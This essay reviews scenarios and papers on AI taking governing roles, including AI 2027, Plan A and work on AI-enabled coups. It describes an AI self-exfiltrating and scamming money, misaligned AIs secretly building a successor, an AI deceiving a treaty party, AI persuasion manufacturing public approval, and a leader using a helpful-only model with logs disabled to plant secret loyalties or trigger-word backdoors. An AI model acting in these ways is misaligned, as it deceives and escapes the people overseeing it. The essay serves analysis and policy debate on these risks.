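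| Peace Through Prophecy | Proven competence, competition, crisis | Administrative | Elected politicians, and after 2040 the treaty governments | Through elected representatives | The betting markets, yes; the treaty's monopoly on advanced AI, probably not |
| Core Central | Proven competence, slow delegation | Administrative, and close to binding | Nobody clearly | Governments join, and the public votes later on merging countries | Doubtful |
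| Shulman's account | Competition, proven competence, slow delegation | Binding, for police and armies | Leaders, within limits that rival factions agree | Elections, and a supermajority for the AI's principles | Yes, unless rulers lock in beliefs |
| Amodei's coalition | Competition, proven competence | Administrative | Governments of the member states | Members' voters elect their governments; other countries accept an offer backed by a stronger army | Amodei wants the lead to last |
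| *A History of the Future* | Slow delegation, competition | Administrative | Owners and officials | Elections continue, but nobody asks the public about AI's role | No, by 2040 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Competition, proven competence, crisis, slow delegation | Binding | The Oversight Committee commands Safer-4; nobody can overrule Consensus-1 | An election and a treaty, both resting on misleading accounts | The committee's power, perhaps; the treaty, only if its terms allow |
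| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Competition, crisis | Binding | Washington directs Elara-3; nobody can overrule Consensus-1 | Governments sign without knowing the real terms | Only if the treaty's terms allow |

### How AI comes to govern

Governments in these scenarios hand work to AI because a rival is doing so, because the AI has done well before, or because an emergency seems to require it. Sometimes they do so gradually, without anyone quite deciding to.

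Competition between states can push governments to adopt AI through fear or through envy. The President in *AI 2027* relies on his AI because China's is close behind, and the armies in Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* automate for similar reasons. Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* also starts from this sort of rivalry. In Peace Through Prophecy, governments mostly copy neighbours that are getting richer. A country that resists envy stays poorer for a while and can adopt AI later, but one that keeps human officers while its enemy's drones decide in milliseconds may be defeated before it can switch. Shulman's argument falls between the two, since a neighbour whose economy has grown a thousand times larger is dangerous even if it means no harm.

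An AI's competence is a better explanation for why people adopt it than for why they can't remove it. If rising living standards were all that kept Core Central in place, a government could drop it after a bad year, but it can't easily do so once every ministry depends on the system.

This dependence can grow even when a legislature votes on every step. Rost describes how lawmakers who see an AI do well in one area might reasonably give it another. Suppose a parliament oversees 40 policy areas and hands two to an AI each year. After fifteen years the AI runs 30, and no member has ever voted on whether an AI should run most of the government.

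Power shifts faster in a crisis. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee within weeks, and to the merger soon after. In Peace Through Prophecy, a day of false alarms in the South China Sea leads governments to nationalise the laboratories. In both scenarios, the emergency gives power to people, and the AI gains its role later because those people rely on it.

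Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Rost recalls the Roman practice of appointing a dictator for at most six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks the practice worked because a dictator lived among people who could shame or punish him, and his advantage over them was limited. The Oversight Committee has no fixed term, and its members have the most capable AI in the country.

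The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the only one of the eight that combines every route. The combinations matter because they remove different ways for a country to stop relying on AI. A country could stop using a competent AI if its rivals weren't using one, and it could wait out an emergency if it still employed the people who used to do the work. In Laine's story, competition makes it hard to stop, and after slow delegation few people remember how to do without the machines. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the slower path in *AI 2040: Plan A* is meant to spread power and keep the changes reversible.

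Hardly any of these futures include a public decision to let an AI govern. The vote in Core Central is about merging countries, and it comes after the AI is already everywhere. In Wagner's scenario, Congress hands its decisions to betting markets, and AI does the research. Shulman comes closest by proposing that a supermajority should approve the principles of an automated army, but this is advice rather than a forecast.

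Public decisions to limit AI are easier to find in these scenarios than public decisions to give it power. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots in Laine's story, American and European politicians demand a human "in the loop", and the governments in Peace Through Prophecy keep the most advanced systems inside secure laboratories. This is probably realistic, because a ministry can bring AI in through a series of contracts, while keeping it out takes a law that someone has to propose and defend. But a forecaster may also leave out a referendum because it would slow down the plot, so its absence is weak evidence that real governments would never hold one.

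### Ten endings and one aligned AI in charge

The Centre for Future Generations chose the nine conditions behind its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* before it wrote any stories. Its team, which worked from August 2024 to April 2025, began with 25 factors. It left out those it saw as causes of the nine, such as a backlash in which more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to shut down AI progress, and those it saw as likely consequences, such as job losses. It asked 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government for criticism, and excluded people with direct ties to the industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the experts' feedback suggested that the rivals might settle into a long stand-off, so the published study has both endings.

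*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and by how few developers control the best systems. The web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings. None of the factors the team lists concerns whether a government lets AI make its decisions. The question of who governs came up only as the writers worked out each story, so the study is a useful contrast with scenarios by people who were already worried about it.

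| Scenario | Who governs in one ending | Who governs in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter: human governments, with AI as an ordinary tool | Decentralised mayhem: human governments, with stronger cyber police |
| Big AI | The agent economy: human governments, a few of which try AI in public services | Silicon blackmail: human governments, facing five American companies that can defy the EU |
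| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: treaty members, which license the AI companies | Unstable pause: Washington and Beijing, under a fragile agreement |
| Arms race | Hot war: governments whose commanders increasingly defer to military AI | Multipolar world: three blocs that inspect one another |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: in practice, AI systems that mostly serve human welfare | Loss of control: misaligned AIs, and then the single AI that they build |

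Aligned AI comes to steer policy in one of the ten endings, and even there it is only roughly aligned. By 2030 in the Take-off scenario, AI runs whole organisations, and their leaders approve its recommendations because they have learned that it is nearly always right. In the cognitive revolution, two families of AI, the American Pantheon and the Chinese Sage, then promote policies that prevent unrest and coordinate so well between countries that something like a world government emerges. Some of the AIs have also developed a strong desire to solve mathematical problems, and they occasionally use resources that people need. Hot war could count as a second case, since commanders defer to AI there too, but the AI is running a war whose aims governments still choose.

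The team gave no likelihoods, so the figure of one in ten isn't a probability. Comparing the cognitive revolution with Licensed utopia is more informative, because researchers also solve the main problems of alignment in Licensed utopia, but humans stay in charge. Treaty members cap how capable a model may be, review the cap every year, and raise it only by supermajority. Licensed companies submit to inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the members share out. Alignment therefore doesn't lead automatically to government by AI, at least in these writers' judgement.

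The timing of a crisis seems to explain much of the difference between the scenarios. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams. AI is still mainly a product at that point, so governments can ask companies to pause without stopping the economy. In Take-off, terrorists use a modified version of Sage to design a virus and release it at an airport in 2029. By then, the intelligence agencies that detect the plot are using superintelligent AI, and governments respond partly with AI-accelerated vaccine programmes. The public is furious, but the state comes out of the crisis relying on AI even more. One team invented both crises, so they show only that the pattern is coherent. Still, they suggest that an early, fairly minor accident might do more for human control than a late, frightening one.

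The study is also less independent of *AI 2027* than it looks. Kokotajlo was among the 20 experts, and the Centre for Future Generations took informal advice from his group. In Loss of control, misaligned AIs negotiate in secret and build a joint successor that serves all their goals. This is close to the race ending of *AI 2027*, but because the two groups had been in contact, the resemblance adds little support for the idea.

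### Consent, fair procedure and results

Most of these futures do best on human welfare. AI ends poverty in *AI 2027*, raises living standards under Core Central, and cures diseases in Amodei's essay. Laine's story is the main exception, because some governments starve or torment their people even as total output soars.

Most of the eight scenarios would need little further defence if good results were enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) warns that a focus on outcomes can hide the importance of procedure. The paper is about how humans should govern AI, but the warning applies at least as well when AI governs. The United Nations University's *Rational opacity* goes further, arguing that a decision can be "statistically optimal and still be unjust" if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

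Suppose officials in a benefits office decide 100,000 disability claims a year and get 90% right, while an AI would get 98% right. The AI would cut the number of wrong decisions from 10,000 to 2,000, so it would be perverse to reject it because its reasoning is obscure. But anyone who wrongly lost a benefit would still need a way to appeal to someone who could reopen the case.

Shulman's plan for automated armies has the fairest procedure, because rival factions examine the AI's behaviour together before any of them depends on it. Peace Through Prophecy is reasonably fair, because the same published index applies to every bill. The symmetric access rule in *AI 2027* is less fair in practice than as written. The treaty in that story is the clearest failure, because one party's AI deceives that party about the terms.

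Consent tends to weaken as the AI's role grows. It is strongest in Computing Counsel, where the advice binds nobody. Administrative AI usually gets consent indirectly, through the elected politicians who adopt it. Consensus-1 has the most power over governments and the least informed consent. This pattern isn't inevitable, since Shulman would ask for more agreement before giving AI a binding role. But a binding treaty appeals most to governments that are frightened and in a hurry, which are unlikely to consult anyone.

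### The circularity problem

Approval is meant to show that a government deserves its power. If an AI can shape what people think, it can also produce that approval, which then shows very little about whether the AI deserves its role.

Suppose an observer thinks a new AI administration is equally likely to be good or bad for the country. If the AI is no more persuasive than an ordinary government, a good administration might win majority approval 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. A favourable poll would then raise the observer's estimate that the administration is good from 50% to 80%. If the AI is so persuasive that a good administration wins approval 95% of the time and a bad one 90%, the same poll would raise the estimate only to 51%.

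The problem is clearest in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain tells its public model to make people feel better about AI, and the administration that backed the company then wins an election. The government had also made peace with China by then, so some of the approval was probably deserved, but nobody could say how much. The same doubt applies to the Chinese protests of 2030, because AIs had spent years planning the coup that followed.

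Core Central's long campaign for unity before the vote and the effect of Amodei's payments on what people value are milder versions of the same problem. Core Central's makers intended it to have this influence, so it did not deceive them, but their intent does not make the vote better evidence of consent.

In the Centre for Future Generations' cognitive revolution scenario, AI mostly keeps the public quiet. The makers of Pantheon and Sage set up entertainment businesses whose personalised material draws people away from politics, while the AIs suppress misinformation. Pantheon itself would probably decide whether a harsh but unproven claim about it counts as misinformation. Earlier, when the American President asked for the model to go public, the company's chief executive resisted until Pantheon persuaded him. By 2032, people are debating what kind of future they want before they settle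 on it for good. AI systems run that debate, and a small bias in how they do so would matter more than any election.

AI advisers can create the problem on a smaller scale. In Computing Counsel, people come to see AIs as persons partly because their own advisers have treated them well. In Shulman's scenario, the ruling party creates the problem on purpose by using AI to make its citizens loyal. His proposal that political rivals build their own models is one of the better solutions, since a model trained by the opposition is less likely to defend the government's AI.

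Peace Through Prophecy mostly avoids manufactured approval, because Congress chooses what to measure and traders lose money when they misjudge a law. There is little need for manufactured approval in Laine's story, since the people with power are content and the rest cannot withdraw anything that matters.

Governments have always shaped the opinions by which people judge them. Schools teach respect for the constitution, and ministers tend to fund new roads before an election. This is a good argument against requiring consent to be free of all government influence. But ministers face opposition politicians and journalists who are about as clever as they are and can point out when they repeat old promises. An AI that was far more persuasive than any of its critics would not face that kind of resistance.

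### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, from April 2026, examines what happens when the rough equality between rulers and ruled disappears. Rost discloses that he runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution that holds one limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. A constitution confines it to that job, and lower levels of government keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do what it is supposed to.

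Rost considers a system that is roughly what Consensus-1 might have been if its designers had been more careful. Consensus-1 itself would fail his conditions at once, because it puts the treaty above any later order. He asks whether the improved version would be acceptable and applies six tests, each of which he treats as necessary.

- **Legitimacy:** whether the AI has a right to rule that people could accept, which takes more than being clever.
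- **Accountability:** whether it has to show its reasoning, justify its decisions and face penalties for doing badly.
- **Corrigibility:** whether people can correct it or shut it down, in practice as well as in law.
- **Non-domination:** whether people have enough control that it couldn't interfere with them as it pleased.
- **Subsidiarity:** whether it does only what lower levels of government can't do well.
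- **Institutional resilience:** whether the rest of government could carry on if it failed.

Rost thinks the failures in accountability and corrigibility come mainly from missing technology, such as tools for reading an AI's reasoning, and might go away. The other four are structural, so they persist however engineers build the system and get worse as the gap in ability grows.

The legitimacy problem rests on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that those in power must be able to justify what they do with reasons that all reasonable citizens can assess. Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, though its maker kept the method secret. Disclosing the method would have solved that problem, but disclosure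 wouldn't help if an AI's decisions depended on thinking that no human mind can do. Rost expects such thinking to be normal, because an AI limited to human ways of reasoning would lose the advantage it was chosen for.

This last step doesn't always hold, because an AI can be better than people by reading more and working faster, and still reach conclusions that they can check. If an AI treaty monitor went through every electricity bill in two countries and reported 4,000 undeclared chips in a particular warehouse, inspectors could go and look. Rost accepts that better engineering might fix the difficulty if it comes from hidden reasoning rather than reasoning beyond human grasp. The cause probably varies from job to job.

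Rost's account of non-domination relies on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. A servant with a kind master is therefore still unfree. In human institutions, the usual remedy is to change the rules or replace the officials. Rost argues that this would not work with the AI, because the domination comes from the difference in ability itself. A parliament might have the legal right to override the AI but be unable to exercise that right, because the AI understood every member better than they understood it.

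Subsidiarity fails because the AI's job would keep growing. A parliament could lose most of its work through voluntary handovers. An emergency might also push the AI beyond its mandate, and legislators would probably approve this afterwards if it had worked. The boundaries are also vague, since an AI that monitors AI chips has some reason to concern itself with chip factories, then with their power supply, and then with energy policy. The European Union's experience is not encouraging. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a formal warning procedure against a proposed EU law on strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, but did not accept that it had overstepped.

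The arrangement would not be resilient, because everything would depend on one system. Several AIs that checked one another would be safer, and Rost thinks good institutional design might solve both this problem and that of the growing mandate. He thinks better institutions won't be enough to secure legitimacy and non-domination, and that philosophers would need new theories.

He also argues that the safeguards would fail together, because nearly every check on an AI depends on whether humans can judge its work. A central bank, by contrast, can keep its reasoning secret and still answer to a committee of legislators, who can refuse to reappoint its governor. The point about shared failure is the most useful idea in the paper, since it also applies to systems well short of superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, ran the same six tests on six existing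 arrangements for governing AI, and argues that disclosure, the usual remedy, does not work against the strongest kinds of opacity.

Rost answers the charge that he rigged the result by choosing democratic tests for an undemocratic ruler. He says existing institutions get mixed results on these tests, with central banks doing well on accountability and the sentencing program doing badly on legitimacy. This answer is reasonable for most of the tests but less convincing for legitimacy, because an AI defined as something whose reasoning people can't follow can't meet a requirement that they follow it.

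### Courts, central banks and the power to take power back

The first argument against Rost is that voters already accept reasoning few of them could follow, such as a constitutional court's judgment or a central bank's model of the economy. In May 1997, days after an election, the British government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates without a referendum, and the arrangement has lasted under several governments. The public judges the Bank mainly by what happens to prices, and Parliament can take the power back.

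Political theory offers some support for AI government without consent. On the fiduciary view, an authority may be legitimate without anyone's consent if it must act in people's interests and they can revoke its power, as a court can remove a trustee who neglects a child's inheritance. Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts on the grounds that no group of people has ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would take, but a superintelligence might at least have the knowledge. Rost himself calls the defence from good results the strongest case for giving AI a role in government and says that nobody should dismiss it.

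In one hypothetical case, an AI sets a country's interest rates with a target of 2% inflation. Its mandate lasts four years, parliament can end it at any time, and a committee of human economists is ready to take over. The public would have all the protections it has with a central bank run by people, and perhaps lower inflation. It is hard to see what would be wrong with this, and Rost's own suggestion, that an AI should have authority only where people can judge the outcomes, comes close to allowing it.

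The arrangement depends on the AI not influencing the figures by which people judge it. Statisticians outside a central bank normally compile the price index. If they started asking the same AI which goods to include, it would be helping to shape the measure of its own performance, and they might need an equally capable AI to notice. Rost goes further and argues that perhaps only a superintelligence could tell whether a measure still captured what people cared about.

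The right to revoke can also weaken from lack of use. After twenty years, no member of the human committee would have real experience of setting rates. Parliament could still dismiss the AI, but if doing so risked a recession, the threat would no longer be very credible. Courts and central banks run by people rarely have this problem, because a country that replaces a judge has other lawyers who do similar work every day.

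Many decisions have no clear measure of success like the inflation rate. If an AI advised giving up a disputed island and ten years of peace followed, its supporters would credit the advice, and its critics would say that there was never going to be a war. Neither side could prove its case. Joseph Raz's idea that people can trust an authority on its record requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is seldom possible in foreign policy.

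The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best is entitled to give the orders. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking but still can't command him to. Central bankers can answer this objection because a legislature gave them their authority. An AI that a parliament appointed to a defined job could give the same answer, but one that gradually acquired the job through a long series of contracts could not. Most of the AIs in these scenarios gain their roles in that gradual way or through decisions that the public never hears about.

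The comparison with central banks therefore works for only some jobs in these scenarios. It fails for Consensus-1, which nobody can dismiss. It fits better when copies of Safer-4 speed up the approval of new drugs in *AI 2027*, because outside doctors can count how many patients recover. But if a drug turned out to be harmful, voters couldn't dismiss Safer-4 through Congress, because it answers to the Oversight Committee.

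## Proposed limits on concentrated control

In *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee control Safer-4 because of the jobs they held when the crisis came, and the scenario leaves open what they do with it. Two weeks after it appeared, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team published its own proposed remedy, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would spread powerful AI among many owners and eventually give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons.

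### Coups without accomplices

Even dictators need other people, as Davidson and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled coups*. Shulman and Amodei made this argument about soldiers and police, and the paper extends it to civil servants. A president who wants to cancel an election needs people to draft the decree, close the polling stations and keep collecting taxes the following month, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

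A leader could openly make the AI workforce loyal to himself, for example by ordering every military AI to obey the commander-in-chief, with no exception for unlawful orders. In peacetime this would look like ordinary discipline and would probably work well. The danger would become apparent only when he gave an order that a human officer would have refused.

A plotter could also secretly make an AI loyal to themselves. A defence ministry might write good rules for its AI and still lose control of it if the company that sold the model had already built in such a loyalty. AIs that help train their successors could pass that loyalty on.

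A few people could gradually gain enough power to stage a coup if they alone could use the best AI and it was willing to help them. It could give them better plans, weapons and propaganda than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within the leading ones. A country with five equally good AI companies would have little concentration between projects, but it could still be in danger if only three people in each company could use the unrestricted model.

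A story by the AI Futures Project suggests that a company head might need few accomplices to subvert his company's alignment training. He has a "helpful-only" copy of Agent-3, which will carry out requests that the ordinary model would refuse. Feeling that his chance to act is slipping away, he orders it to subvert the training in his favour. The AI needs access to certain databases and computing clusters, and it needs some monitors and logs switched off for a while. He already has many of the necessary permissions, some of them quietly collected over the past month. To get the rest, he falsely tells a few submissive employees that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats, which is easy to believe because the company has just discovered Chinese spies.

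None of these employees has to want a dictatorship, and the company head hasn't quite chosen one either, because he tells himself he can decide later whether to use the loyal AIs. This makes the story more believable, since many people who would never plan a coup might be tempted to keep the option. The Oversight Committee's open logs would be little protection against someone who could switch them off. Requiring two people from different departments to approve disabling a log would be better, although he might find two people who would comply.

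### Safeguards against a president and a chief executive

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

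The last of these, buying AI from several companies, is probably the easiest to adopt, because governments already avoid relying on a single supplier for other things. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's AI, a corrupt chief executive at one of them would control only that quarter and would face the other three. This works only if the four companies didn't all start from the same model. It also wouldn't stop a president who openly ordered all four to make their systems obey him, so the principles for government use matter as well.

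Watching how a model behaves is a poor way to find some secret loyalties. Suppose that a loyalty appears only when someone types a particular sequence of five words, chosen at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about three million years to get through them. An auditor would do better to examine how the company trained the model, or to look inside it, which requires much more access than companies now give outsiders.

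Closer government oversight would also give the government more power. Officials who could inspect a company's training in full detail could catch a disloyal chief executive, but they could also pressure the company to make its AI loyal to them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if only the government can see inside the companies, nobody can tell whether the president has secretly ordered the AIs to side with him in a constitutional crisis. His team proposes letting the public see inside the companies too.

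### Plan A: slow down, publish and spread

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who helped with both scenarios, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), stressing that the post gives only his own opinion. By his account, the American government makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it has a reason to.

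The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then track down existing chips through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use. The team estimates the governments could find 98.5% of these chips this way. All the chips go into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train models there, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs spend the following years on alignment research.

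In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles.

1. **Buy time.** Governments prohibit the sudden leap in ability that would follow if AIs took over AI research at full speed.
2. **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models. Conversations with customers are supposed to stay private, and companies don't release the trained models themselves, so terrorists can't strip out the safeguards.
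3. **Spread AI broadly.** Several companies in several countries reach about the same level, and people everywhere can use the results.
4. **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it. American data centres might stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack is less likely to start a world war.

Kokotajlo compares published training methods to the ingredients list on a packet of food. If researchers found that Claude favoured Anthropic, anyone could check whether the company had trained it to do so. He thinks competition among several companies would not be enough without this openness, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still rule together as an oligarchy. If full publication proved politically impossible, he would accept independent auditors who can check the companies' answers,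 but people would have to trust the auditors not to be corrupt and to do a hard job without discussing what they saw.

Change is still rapid in the slowdown scenario, where only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling permits for chips and robots, and they pay the proceeds to citizens. Kokotajlo counts these payments as a limit on concentrated power because they spread wealth that would otherwise go to a few companies. But Kulveit and colleagues warned that a state that pays everyone's income also gains power over everyone.

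When asked whether these limits would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said, "I don't think it's enough." He would add honest AI advisers for voters and a ban on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Lie detectors could help voters test politicians, or help a ruler find disloyal officials. He thinks a ban on them might leave the ruler with the only lie detector, so he would prefer that many independent companies build them.

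Kokotajlo also doesn't claim that the plan is safe, and mentions a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt something like it. Its authors put the chance of such adoption at between 5% and 20%. In a podcast episode from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo explains why he has already changed his estimate of that chance.

### The handover

Alexander explains why the pause can't last forever. Governments break agreements, and he cites the New START arms control treaty, which lost force in stages between 2023 and 2026. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI after more than a decade. Ordinary hardware also keeps improving, and eventually a university laboratory could train an AI that once required a data centre the size of a city. The plan therefore has to reach some safer state within a decade or two.

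In that safer state, an AI has a binding role. By about 2040, in this account, the remaining dangers come mostly from people, who might break the deal, cheat on it or start a nuclear war. Once everyone is very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, governments hand them the sovereignty layer, which is the final say over force and treaties. Humans, including the American president and the Chinese leader, keep the policy layer, which is day-to-day government. An aligned AI controls the missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason.

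The AIs that receive this power are about as capable as the best human experts, and they build superintelligence afterwards. In the story this happens soon, but Alexander says that is only to keep the plot moving. Once the missiles are under safe control, he would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs needed that long.

No government is forced to make the handover. Kokotajlo expects by the mid-2030s researchers could have AIs that are honest in every situation tested, but no proof that they would stay honest in new ones. A large workforce of these AIs might then find methods that give stronger guarantees. If they didn't, the pause could continue. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that anyone would get this far, because they expect officials to have already approved an AI that only seems aligned.

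A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, notes that the team seems careful never to call the handover wise. This caution is sensible, because the example of the mad missile launch shows very little about how the arrangement would work in ordinary circumstances.

The scope of the sovereignty layer is unclear. If it covers only nuclear weapons and treaties, a president could still use robot police to stay in office after losing an election. If it covers all use of force, an AI could veto a mayor's order for police to clear a square. A treaty can reach just as far into ordinary politics. If it caps the number of robots in each country, a parliament that wants to build more houses with robots has to ask whether its plan is housing policy or a breach of the cap. Whoever answers such questions decides how much government is left for people, and that would presumably be the AI, unless its rules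 gave the job to a court.

### Who writes the rules

In Alexander's account, the countries spend part of the 2030s debating what the AIs should value, including how far they should obey governments, follow the will of humanity or look for moral truth on their own. He expects each country to end up either giving its AIs its own values or leaving the choice to companies and individuals. He then expects the AIs to bargain with one another over any conflicts. The review quotes a passage of the scenario in which, by 2038, different AIs have different goals, which engineers can write directly into them.

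Whoever governs a country just before the handover to AI could have a power that no later government would have. For example, an American president in 2039 could add a clause telling the AI that controls the missiles to treat his party's judges as the final authority on who holds office. Transparency would let the public see the clause, and if it caused an outcry, Congress might remove it in time. But transparency would not give the public a vote on the clause, and a year later no president could change it.

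Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are already in effect writing the rules of a new system of government, without input from citizens. Total research transparency would require companies to publish their rules but still let them choose those rules, so it would answer only part of this complaint.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan overlooks how AI could further concentrate power within China's Party-state. An AI that protected the lawful government against a coup would, in China, protect the Communist Party, and it might treat a democratic uprising as disorder it was built to stop. If its designers told it to side with the people instead, the Party would not let it control the missiles.

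The team is also unsure whether the AIs would be wise enough. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked how AIs would settle questions such as what counts as torture. A team member replied that by then people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. This difficulty matters because deciding which ruler is legitimate takes much more philosophy than refusing to launch missiles for a madman.

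### A disputed order

Suppose a president loses the 2044 election, calls the result fraudulent and refuses to leave office in January. The Senate recognises his opponent, the House of Representatives recognises him, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled. That week a hostile navy blockades an ally, and he orders nuclear bombers into the air. The AI has to decide who is president before it can decide whether to obey, because a lawful president might reasonably give this order and a coup leader might give it to look like a lawful president.

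A human general would face the same dilemma, but other officers could disagree with him. Under Plan A, one AI, or several with the same training, would make the decision. That decision would probably settle the dispute, as the army's did in the Latin American crises that Shulman recalled. The AI would then have decided an election, although its formal authority covers only force.

Shulman's proposal that rival factions rehearse such crises with the AI beforehand would help a great deal. The two parties could rehearse this case in 2038 and agree that the AI should keep the bombers on the ground until the court ruled, unless an attack on the country had already begun. But they can't rehearse everything, and a losing candidate could study the published rules to find a crisis they missed.

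### Can people take the power back?

Before 2040, governments could still change the deal by lengthening the pause, lowering the ceiling or, at great cost, letting the deal collapse and destroying the new data centres. A commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that one change would be permanent even then, because nobody can make companies' research secret again after they have published it. The commenter thought that so much uncertainty about the right policy was a reason to prefer plans that people can amend later.

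The handover itself is much harder to reverse. If one president could cancel it, a coup leader would do so and launch the missiles on his first day. If nobody could, a flaw that appeared in 2050 would remain. One compromise is a slow exit that requires broad agreement, such as a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, repeated after a year. This would prevent a coup leader from cancelling the handover quickly but still let the country end it after a real change of mind. Neither Alexander's account nor Kokotajlo's interview describes such a clause.

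Even a well-drafted exit clause has two weaknesses. First, enforcing it might depend partly on the rival's power to destroy a country's data centres, but the AIs would have been given control over war and treaties. Second, by 2050 nearly everyone would have consulted AI advisers for fifteen years, so a vote to keep the arrangement would raise the circularity problem, in which AI helps produce the approval that justifies its role.

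### Dry tinder

Davidson later objected to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back AI's abilities while the number of chips keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures of dry wood inside the walls. The team estimates that each tenfold increase in chips would make an uncontrolled leap to superintelligence about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the leap would be 25 times as fast as without a deal, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the leap would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day.

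He also points out that the plan increases the number of countries and companies that could make the leap. This puts two of its aims in conflict. Spreading AI widely makes a coup harder, because no group has the only strong model, but it also means more groups might cheat, and one group cheating could be enough.

The plan relies on each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that anyone would notice cheating in time, and doubts even more that a government would carry out the threat. In the team's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If both destroyed everything built since the deal, they would fall back on stored chips, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would also lose most of its economy, since the factories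 and robots that could rebuild the data centres would also have to be destroyed. A Chinese leader who caught the Americans cheating would therefore have a strong reason to join the race rather than carry out the threat.

By the same figures, the destruction would give the United States a large relative advantage, so an American president who valued a lead over China more than growth might make a false accusation to start it.

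Davidson suggests that reliable AIs could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but it would also hand power to AIs sooner. They would make binding decisions about an act of war in the early or mid-2030s, when Kokotajlo expects them to be trustworthy only in familiar situations. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10%, and a single false alarm would wreck both economies.

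Some replies weaken the objection. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argued that extra chips can't shorten every step of research, since a week-long experiment still takes a week. The sympathetic review adds that knowledge of alignment would also have improved by then, and that people and AIs would have some control over the speed. One of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, said that a secret project would have about thirty times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to use the legal AIs without detection. That is a good answer on hidden laboratories, but it doesn't help if a government openly seizes known data centres.

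Davidson proposes instead to stop making more chips and improve AI slowly through better software. He isn't sure that this is safer, because AIs that rely on more computing power may be easier to understand. But he points out that a country would find it far easier to add chips later than to destroy them, so he would start with software. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

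### A deal without a court

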